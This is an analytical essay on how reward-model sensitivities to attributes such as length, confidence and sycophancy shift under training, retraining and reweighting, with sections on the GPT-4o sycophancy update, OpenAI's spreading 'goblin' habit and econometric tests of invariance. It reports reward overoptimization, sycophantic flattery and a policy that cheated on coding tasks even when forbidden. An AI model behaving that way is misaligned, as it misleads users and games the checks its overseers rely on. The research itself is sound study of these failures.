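Lamparth and colleagues produce drift by adding the square of the first attribute to the reward. When that attribute averages 0 in the audit data, its regression coefficient is 1.0. When the average is 1.5 standard deviations lower, the coefficient is −1.4, although the reward function is the same. A correction based on the first audit would therefore subtract a reward for the attribute, while one based on the second would add a reward for it. Centering the data would not prevent the sign change, since the coefficients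 would then be 1 and −2.

The same method then has opposite effects on the policy. The first correction lowers the true reward by 0.10, and the second raises it by 0.14. The first audit measured the coefficient accurately because it used the reference policy's own distribution, but the resulting correction was harmful. The attribute was correlated with quality, so removing the reward for it lowered quality too. The reward function is invented and was chosen because its averages have exact formulas. The example proves that a sign change is possible, but it does not show how often one occurs in real reward models.

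### Length traded for confidence

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train 3-billion-parameter Llama policies against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens of a response, with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies for 600 steps at each value.

| Average over four policies | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
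|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence would not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes seen with it.

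It is less clear that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them directly, as in the example with a negative correlation. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. Perhaps the shorter answers left the policy less room to work out the facts, which would make the result mostly an overcorrection. Listing one more attribute, such as how much reasoning comes before the answer, might help distinguish these explanations.

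The penalty may not have removed a bias, because Lamparth and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by hand instead of estimating the reward model's reliance on length. They also cite Fein and colleagues' finding that recent reward models can favor short responses, because developers had balanced the lengths in the training data. If this reward model did too, the penalty made an existing bias worse. For an audit, whether the penalty counts as removing a bias matters less than the experiment's result that changing the reward for one attribute can alter others that nobody was monitoring.

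The tendency to give in to a user showed no statistically significant change in the GRPO runs, although a correlation in fixed data sugg ​ested that it might. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the author to be at fault. Responses that took the author's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length could favor them. This correlation in one set of responses poorly predicted the effect of training on another, though the two measures of sycophancy also differ.

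### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. The first was the length calibration that had nearly removed the pooled correlation between score and length. With this calibration, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points in one case. The second correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation. It improved the results for four of the five reward models.

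They then surveyed 30 published corrections for reward models and preference training. Five, including the two that were retested, had lowered the true reward in at least one setting. The papers on another 12 reported better results on the policy's own responses but did not track a stated list of other attributes. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure how quality changed on the policy's responses. None of the papers measured confidence on those responses, although a length correction seems likely to affect it.

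The survey is evidence about reporting, so it doesn't show that most corrections fail, and the twelve successes may well be real. Clean success is also a demanding standard, since every other spurious attribute must stay the same within measurement error. The stronger reason for caution is that benchmark scores sometimes fail to predict training results even for uncorrected reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a popular accuracy benchmark, produced the weakest policy.

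### What preferences leave unidentified

If regression on fixed data isn't enough, preference data limit how far a developer can get by training a reward model with the right structure from the start. Comparisons leave a harmless constant undetermined for each prompt, and they may also leave open which attribute people cared about.

Suppose every comparison pairs a correct response with an incorrect one that is one unit shorter, and the correct one is always preferred. A reward of two points for correctness, a reward of two points per unit of length, and a reward of one point for each would all fit these choices equally well. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. But the three rewards would train very different policies once the policy could write long answers that are wrong.

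The auditor of a trained reward model is in a better position, because they can lengthen a wrong answer and see whether the score rises. This test shows which of the three rewards the network learned, but not which one the labelers had in mind, so it can't show whether the sensitivity to length is a fault. It might be only partly a fault, since a longer answer can be better because it covers more.

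Labelers also differ from one another. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Findeis and colleagues (2025) in which a rule favoring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant human choices in one dataset and 41% in another. In a mental-health study they also cite, three psychiatrists rated identical responses with the same rubric, with agreement between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In interviews, the differences were traced to incompatible clinical frameworks. Averaging over more raters would measure a mixture of those frameworks more precisely, but the mixture would still depend on which raters were chosen.

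### Training on edited answers

One remedy is to create the comparisons that ordinary data lack. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They assume that true quality depends only on a few causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and that any effect of other attributes on the recorded choices is spurious. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) names the causal attributes for a question, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes.

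Each rewrite forms a training pair with the original answer, labeled so that the version with more of the causal attribute wins. A second kind of pair teaches the reward model what to ignore. Srivastava and colleagues take two answers, attach them to an unrelated question, and label the result a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

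which is smallest at $\Delta = 0$. The answers may differ in length, format and tone, but neither answers the question, so the reward model learns to score them equally. Nobody has to list the spurious attributes in advance. The final training set keeps only those edited pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, such data can recover the true reward with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one causal attribute and no spurious ones. Real rewrites violate this, as they acknowledge, because making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The ties are meant to deal with such side effects, but a network could satisfy them by giving no reward for length in irrelevant answers while still rewarding it in relevant ones.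 This interaction between length and relevance would matter under optimization because a policy in training mostly writes relevant answers.

The benchmark results suggest that the method does more than that. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and Bradley-Terry training, Crome reached 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training and 83.5% for an earlier augmentation method called RRM. When Gemma was trained to compare two answers directly, Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 ways of rewording or cluttering the benchmark's text. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, but on the reworded version the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content.

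On policy outputs, Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-N with responses from Gemma and asked GPT-4 which selected response was better.

| N | Crome's choice better | Ordinary reward model's choice better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

The lead grows from 14 to 23 points, which they interpret as robustness to the rare faults that appear at large N. But at every N, Crome won about two comparisons for each one it lost. The lead grows because there are fewer ties, presumably because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response out of 32 than out of 4. This is still a good result, since the advantage didn't shrink as selection became stricter. However, best-of-32 is at most 2.5 nats from the reference policy, while reinforcement learning reached 112 nats or more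 in the rent study. Win rates also don't show whether the selected answers became longer or more confident.

### Penalizing dependence on an attribute

Another approach starts from attributes that the developer already distrusts. Srivastava and colleagues describe the method of Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025; again a different group from the rent study's), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, as regularization against spurious factors chosen in advance. The method, called causal rewards, adds a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a similarity function $k$, its square is

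$$\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $v$ and $v'$ from the other. If $u$ is the score of a short response and $v$ the score of a long one, a small value means that the two groups receive similar scores.

Equalizing score distributions is different from removing a feature's effect on individual scores. In the earlier collection, responses with lists were more often correct, so a reward model that ignored lists still gave average scores of 0.8 with a list and 0.2 without one. A penalty in this simple form would be high there even though the reward model has no bias. To equalize the averages while still rewarding correctness, the model would have to subtract 0.6 points for a list, which would be a pure bias against lists in a collection where lists and correctness are unrelated. Comparing scores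 only within groups of equal quality would avoid the problem, but the developer would need to know the quality of each response.

### Editing the last layer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. Most reward models end with a linear layer, so the score is $w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the response. The method changes only $w$. It first trains a small network to find a signal in $h$ for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. The training uses natural differences between responses and rewrites that raise or lower most of the attributes.

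For each attribute $a$, Liu and colleagues compute $C_a$, the covariance between $h$ and the attribute's signal, and set

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, $w_a^\top C_a = 0$, so the edited score has no covariance with the attribute's signal on the data used to compute $C_a$. The method uses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the score varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. This requires responses and scores but no human choices.

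Having to choose again for each dataset is evidence that these sensitivities depend on the responses. For the same 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, sycophancy ranked first on one benchmark and length on another. The zero covariance also holds only on the data where Liu and colleagues measured it. Imposing it, like penalizing differences in score distributions, removes any reward for quality that accompanies the attribute along that direction, and the accuracy constraint limits this loss only on the original preference data.

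The benchmark gains look large but do not rule out overcorrection. One of the three benchmarks consists of 1,000 pairs in which the human vote went to the shorter response, and the other response was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. BiasReducer raised average accuracy on these pairs from 33% to 51%, but a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%.

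Liu and colleagues also trained policies, the more informative test. They ran GRPO for 80 rounds with the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the resulting policies' responses to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
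| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward reduced needless length in both policies without an obvious loss of quality. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because with 100 prompts each percentage point is a single response. Among the evaluations of the three methods for learning structure, this one comes closest to the test that Lamparth and colleagues call for, because it covers quality and more than one attribute on the trained policies' own responses. The judge was also asked about unsupported confidence, but the reported results omit it, and confidence is the attribute that rose in the length-penalty experiment. Liu and colleagues selected the edits before training and kept them fixed, so it is also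 unclear whether the method would choose the same edits for the responses the policies wrote 80 rounds later.

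## When the reward itself changes

Liu and colleagues held their edited reward fixed for 80 rounds, but commercial developers keep changing theirs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes constant experiments with new reward signals and five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time.

A frozen reward function is one of the conditions for a stable average sensitivity. Retraining the reward model on a policy's newer responses can change the sensitivity even for a single text. Adding a reward signal or reweighting the existing ones changes the total reward but not its components. Changing which people or models supply the judgments has no effect until those judgments enter the reward.

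### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Retraining can change a sensitivity even if the labelers' preferences stay the same. Suppose the amount of formatting $f$ has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, with a normal distribution, and labelers value it at $f - f^2/4$. They like formatting up to $f = 2$ and dislike any more. The reward model can learn only a straight line, $\theta f$. The best line for responses with average formatting $m$ has the slope $\theta = 1 - m/2$, and KL-penalized training against that line moves average formatting from 0 to $\theta/\beta$. If the developer collects comparisons of the trained policy's responses, fits a new reward model to them and trains again from the reference policy, the next slope is

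$$\theta_{k+1} = 1 - \frac{\theta_k}{2\beta}.$$

| Comparisons used | β | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Slope that would repeat itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Newest only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Newest only | 0.25 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −5 | 0.33 |
| All so far | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, an auditor would find that a unit of formatting adds one point to the reward in odd rounds and nothing in even rounds. This slope settles under weaker optimization pressure and swings further each round under stronger pressure. Keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds also makes it settle, because each new slope is then the average of the slopes from every round so far.

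The labelers' curve is structural here, and the fitted slope is a reduced form. A reward model that could learn the curve would recover $f - f^2/4$ in every round. A sensitivity can therefore stay the same after retraining if the labelers keep the same preferences, the reward model can represent them, and the old comparisons were enough to identify them. Some sensitivities ought to disappear, such as a reward for length learned from comparisons in which the correct answer was always longer.

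A developer might also continue training from the latest policy, and measure the KL penalty from it, instead of going back to the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, the slope then falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and approaches zero, while average formatting rises toward 2. An auditor who tested only the latest reward model would find almost no reward for formatting, even though rewards in earlier rounds had produced all of the policy's formatting.

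### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of loop in general. Their opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that arises when model $\theta$ is in use. With a loss $\ell$ that measures prediction error, a model is performatively stable if

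$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Refitting a stable model to the data it causes gives the same model back. A stable model is like people's forecasts in Lucas's examples, which are correct given the behavior they produce. The last column of the table lists the stable slopes.

Retraining converges to a stable model if changes in the model don't shift the data too much. Perdomo and colleagues assume that changing $\theta$ by one unit moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, that the loss curves upward with strength at least $\gamma$, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$, so retraining converges if this factor is below 1. Their counterexamples show that retraining can fail if any one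 of these assumptions doesn't hold. In the formatting example the factor is $1/(2\beta)$, which is why the slope settles at $\beta = 1$ but not at 0.5.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. If the forecast is $0.5 + \theta X$, where $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the true chance is $0.5 + 0.2X + 0.25\,\theta X$, retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and converges to 0.267. But $\theta = 0.4$ has a lower squared error on the data it causes (0.170 compared with 0.179), because forecasts further from 0.5 make the coin more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error.

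A reward model's error measures how well it predicts judgments, not how good a policy it trains. A stable reward model would keep its sensitivities through another round of retraining, which would be useful to an auditor even if some of them were faults. The theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. That assumption fails when developers continue training from the latest policy, because the responses then also depend on every earlier reward model.

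### Four rounds of overoptimization

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this loop with language models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labelers and supplied the gold reward. In each of four rounds, the researchers used it to label pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a small reward model on those labels, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the small model. They ran most configurations eight times.

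Overoptimization became less severe with each round, though the gains were small after the third and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that distance as long as the policy restarted from its original checkpoint, regardless of how Wolf and colleagues combined the comparisons.

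Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, as in the formatting example, but most of that advantage may come from having more data. When Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, a mixture of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than new ones alone. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not match training on all the comparisons when the reward models had 70 million parameters, but it came close with larger ones.

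Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. Training new reward models did not undo what these policies had already learned. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth.

Wolf and colleagues point out that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimized. But they doubt that the convergence theorem applies, because a small change in a reward model can greatly change the best policy. With their KL penalty of 0.0001 per nat, raising a response's reward by 0.001 multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by about 22,000.

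The gold reward never changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of retraining. The small reward models came to agree better with the gold reward. But Wolf and colleagues compared the overall distributions of scores, not the sensitivity to any attribute, so we can't tell whether the models' sensitivity to length, for example, stabilized or kept changing. In every round, the two distributions of scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough.

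New labels for every round are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reweights the old comparisons toward the current policy's responses instead. An exact correction would require a new reward model after every policy update, which would take too much computation.

### Adding and reweighting signals

Developers often combine several rewards into a weighted sum, $r = \sum_j w_j r_j$. The individual effect of an attribute is the same weighted sum of its effects on the components. Prices, average treatment effects and regression coefficients combine the same way if the auditor measures them all on the same responses, but flip rates don't. Each component's sensitivities stay the same when the weights change, so the auditor can calculate the new total without rescoring the responses.

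Suppose the main reward model subtracts 0.5 points when a response agrees with a user's false belief, and a model of user feedback adds 0.8. If the feedback model has weight $w$ and the main model has weight $1-w$, agreement changes the total reward by $-0.5 + 1.3w$.

| Weight on user feedback | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of agreement on total reward | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.11 | +0.15 |

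The sign changes at a weight of 38%, although neither component has changed. An added signal can also weaken the penalty for agreement without favoring agreement, because GRPO divides scores by their spread within each group of responses. If the main reward has a spread of 1 and the developer adds an unrelated signal with the same spread, the total has a spread of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35 standard deviations.

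Knowing the total reward still isn't enough to predict what the policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty changed the reward by an exact amount per token, but stated confidence rose anyway. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that a policy trained on several rewards can also be sensitive to the mixture of training data.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on May 2, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which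 had been holding sycophancy in check."

OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. Offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, as did trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update.

The user trials were a weak check on the new signal because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A policy that had learned to earn approval by agreeing would probably do well on them. Testing each change individually could also miss a problem, since several changes may each increase agreement too little to notice but have a large effect together. A factorial design, like the one Wang and colleagues used for edits to a reward model, can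 reveal these combined effects.

The case fits the weighted-sum example well, since a total reward can stop penalizing agreement while every component stays the same. If that happened, an audit of the main reward model alone would have stayed accurate but been misleading about the update. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company published neither the reward weights nor any sensitivities measured before training. The feedback signal may have rewarded agreement directly or only diluted the penalty. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

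### A reward for goblins

A reward can also change behavior in conversations where the developer never applies it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). By GPT-5.4, the company had traced much of the increase to "Nerdy", an optional personality with its own system prompt and reward signal. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as all other conversations.

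OpenAI then audited the rewards. For each task, it compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This naive within-task difference is a poor estimate of the word's own effect on the reward, but it is suitable for predicting whether the word would spread. The 76.2% counts datasets and doesn't measure how large the difference was.

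OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The covariance identity can't predict this because it leaves out the weights that a network shares across prompts. A sensitivity measured under the Nerdy prompt could therefore have been correct without predicting the increase in other conversations.

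The habit also outlasted the reward. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and that model's fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward makes a verbal habit more common, developers reuse the responses as training examples, and the next model learns the habit from them. Testing the current reward would not reveal where the behavior came from, as in the formatting example where training continued from the latest policy.

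In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four behaviors under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. When the smaller model was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. Behaviors generally spread less when the training prompt produced internal activity further from the model's default, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models.

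Sycophancy taught under other prompts spread more widely after earlier goblin training with no system prompt, and the gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. These models learned from written examples rather than a reward. In a separate reinforcement learning test, a policy that learned to cheat on coding tasks under one prompt cheated 50% of the time under that prompt and 54% of the time under a prompt that forbade it. Spread between prompts can therefore occur outside OpenAI's models, and with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

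OpenAI's account is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favored creature words, but the company measured this after noticing the habit, using responses from training. We don't know what an audit of the starting policy would have found, or whether that policy wrote "goblin" often enough to test the reward's preference for it. We also can't tell from the account how much of the later increase came from shared weights and how much from reused responses.

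### Different judges

The people who compare responses may change, or the same people may start to judge differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who work under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction $f$ of judgments come from raters in that state, and the state changes the probability of choosing one response by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

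$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, two responses that were equally popular would split 53 to 47, and a reward model fitted to those choices would score one of them 0.12 points above the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap would multiply the optimal policy's odds of producing the higher-scored response rather than the other by 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure the shift more precisely but would not remove it. Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels provide only about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

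All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured the size of the effect or shown that it occurs in preference labeling, and most evidence of strain comes from moderators of harmful content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could test the idea. One is that raters favor unconditional validation more as they see more distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters can check this. Another is that trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions. Their planned pilot would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work on three public checkpoints of one model, but it could not show that raters' stress is the cause.

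If the hypothesis is right, sensitivities on neutral questions should stay valid after the shift, because $\delta$ is near zero there. On emotional prompts, they could change even if the raters' preferences are simple. Suppose validation adds two points in half the judgments and nothing in the other half. After averaging the resulting probabilities, the fitted effect of validation is 0.8 points when the two responses are otherwise tied and 1.2 when the validating one is otherwise two points behind. Combining judges can therefore create an interaction that neither group has, whereas a weighted sum of two reward models averages their effects exactly.

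The same reasoning applies to language models that act as judges. Replacing a judge that scores responses directly during training changes the reward immediately, while replacing one that only labels comparisons has no effect until someone trains a reward model or policy on the new labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that GPT-4o both wrote some of the fine-tuning responses and rated the preference comparisons for the model they plan to study, so a judge's style could pass to another model without any human rater. Checking a reward model against held-out labels would not reveal such a shift if the same judges had also supplied those labels.

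## How economists test for invariance

Economists can seldom try out a new policy rule to see whether their equations still hold under it, but they can check whether a relation held through past policy changes.

### Weak and super exogeneity

Suppose an economist regresses $y$, the amount of money people hold, on $z$, the interest rate. Leaving out past values, the joint distribution of the two splits into

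$$p(y_t, z_t) = p(y_t \mid z_t;\, \phi_1)\; p(z_t;\, \phi_2).$$

The parameters $\phi_1$ describe the regression, including its intercept, slope and error variance. The parameters $\phi_2$ describe how interest rates behave, which depends on the central bank.

The interest rate is weakly exogenous for the slope if $\phi_1$ alone determines the slope and knowing $\phi_2$ would not narrow down $\phi_1$. The economist can then ignore how interest rates are set. *Exogeneity* (Engle, Hendry and Richard, 1979) describes this as conditioning on a variable without losing relevant information. Weak exogeneity is enough to estimate a slope within one regime, but $\phi_1$ may still change when $\phi_2$ does. Super exogeneity, which the same economists defined in a 1983 article, also requires $\phi_1$ to stay the same under a stated class of changes in $\phi_2$, as in Hurwicz's definition of "structural".

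Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, use an example in which people respond to the $z$ they expect, $\mu$, so that average $y$ is $\beta\mu$. Actual $z$ is $\mu$ plus a surprise, and $y$ moves by $\gamma$ for each unit of surprise. The regression is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid z] = \gamma z + (\beta - \gamma)\mu.$$

If $\beta = \gamma$, the expectation drops out and the regression stays valid when $\mu$ changes. Suppose instead that $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1.5$. While $\mu$ is constant, the regression gives a slope of 2 and the last term becomes part of the intercept. If the government then raises $\mu$ by 6, the regression predicts that $y$ will rise by 12, but $y$ rises by 9.

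### Matching the dates of the breaks

In this example, a shift in $\mu$ must also shift the regression of $y$ on $z$ at the same date. Hendry and Santos turn that into a test that doesn't require the economist to know when policy changed:

1. Model $z$ from past values of the variables. Add an indicator for every period, equal to one in that period and zero otherwise, and keep the indicators that are statistically significant. There are as many indicators as observations, so the simplest version tries half of them at a time.
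2. Add the surviving indicators to the regression of $y$ on $z$.
3. Test whether their coefficients are all zero. If the test rejects this, the relation between $y$ and $z$ broke when the process for $z$ did, and super exogeneity fails.

Hendry and Santos applied the test to British money demand from 1964 to 1989, a period that included an oil crisis and the introduction of value-added tax. Indicators for ten dates were significant in the equations for spending, inflation and the interest rate. Adding these indicators to the money equation gave an F-statistic of 1.28, which is not significant. With a looser threshold in the first step, 37 indicators were kept and the test just rejected invariance at the 5% level. They call this minimal evidence against super exogeneity, though 37 extra coefficients are a lot for about 100 observations.

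Tests of this kind mainly detect changes in averages. In one simulation, Hendry and Santos drastically changed every coefficient of a two-variable system but kept both long-run averages the same. A standard test for breaks, run at the 1% level, rejected stability less than 13% of the time. When they changed only the intercepts, by five times the standard deviation of the errors, the test rejected stability almost every time.

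### How often a test misses a real break

Hendry and Santos also simulated the example with $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1.5$, where the relation does break. The table shows how often the test detected the break at a nominal false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

| Shift in the mean of z (standard deviations) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 periods, shift in the last 20 | 3% | 5% | 43% | 95% |
| 300 periods, shift in the last 50 | 4% | 22% | 95% | 100% |
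| 100 periods, date of the shift known | 40% | 93% | 99% | 99% |

With 100 quarters (25 years) of data, the test detected a shift of two standard deviations only 5% of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. Most of the loss of power comes from having to find the dates of the shifts first.

Most economists believed in the Lucas critique, though little evidence supported it. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, argued that the evidence was scarce because the super exogeneity test had low power. In a simulated business-cycle economy where the critique mattered a good deal, the test could not detect it in small samples.

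Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's economy was unrealistic, and ran simulations with estimated models and estimated changes in the Federal Reserve's behavior. People in these economies look ahead, and the policy rule changes halfway through 60 years of quarterly data. Rudebusch fitted equations without expectations to the data and applied the Chow test, which compares one regression over the whole period with separate regressions before and after a known date. Across three forward-looking economies and three rule changes, the median rejection rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%, compared with about 5% for a stable relation.

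Rudebusch concluded that the critique had modest practical importance. He doubted that low power explained the missing breaks, because tests had found breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in several models built to be structural. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports that the 2005 journal version kept both conclusions.

The argument about power is weak because power depends on the size of the break, so detecting other breaks doesn't show that a test can detect the breaks in these simulations. Every forward-looking simulation contained a break, so a 6% rejection rate shows that the test had low power. The better argument is that the breaks were small. When Rudebusch traced how output and inflation reacted to shocks, equations fitted under different rules produced similar results. This is compatible with Lindé's result, since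 a test can miss small breaks in one economy and large ones in another. Rudebusch also warned that stability under past changes would not make the equations suitable for rules unlike those used in the past.

Failing to reject invariance can be very weak evidence for it, as one of the simulated coefficients shows. The coefficient of output on its own previous value averaged 1.05 under an early rule and 0.96 under a later one, each with a standard error of 0.09. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.09^2 + 0.09^2} = 0.127$, so a 5% test on this coefficient alone would detect the change about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 16 times as much data, or 470 years under each rule.

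Suppose an economist initially thinks a break of this size is as likely as no break. If a test has 11% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, failing to detect a break lowers the probability of one from 50% to 48%. With 80% power, the same result would lower it to 17%. Anyone who reports that a relation passed such a test should therefore report the test's power against a break large enough to matter.

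Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found that one reason the Chow test has low power is that it assumes errors have the same variance before and after the break, when a change of policy can alter the variance too. In their simulations, the variance of the errors in the output and inflation equations fell by more than half. The standard test detected the breaks in these equations at most 10% of the time, and correcting for the change in variance raised the detection rates about fivefold. The corrected test also found instability in actual US data, where the standard test had not.

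The size of that improvement depends on how Lubik and Surico modeled the 1970s. They assumed the Federal Reserve responded so weakly to inflation that expectations could become self-fulfilling, a case Rudebusch had excluded by adjusting the early rules. When they switched between two rules that both prevented self-fulfilling expectations, the correction made much less difference.

Even a powerful test covers only changes that have already happened. As a claim about all changes, super exogeneity "must remain a conjecture until refuted," in the words of the 1983 article, which Vansteenberghe quotes.

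### Interventions small enough for old estimates

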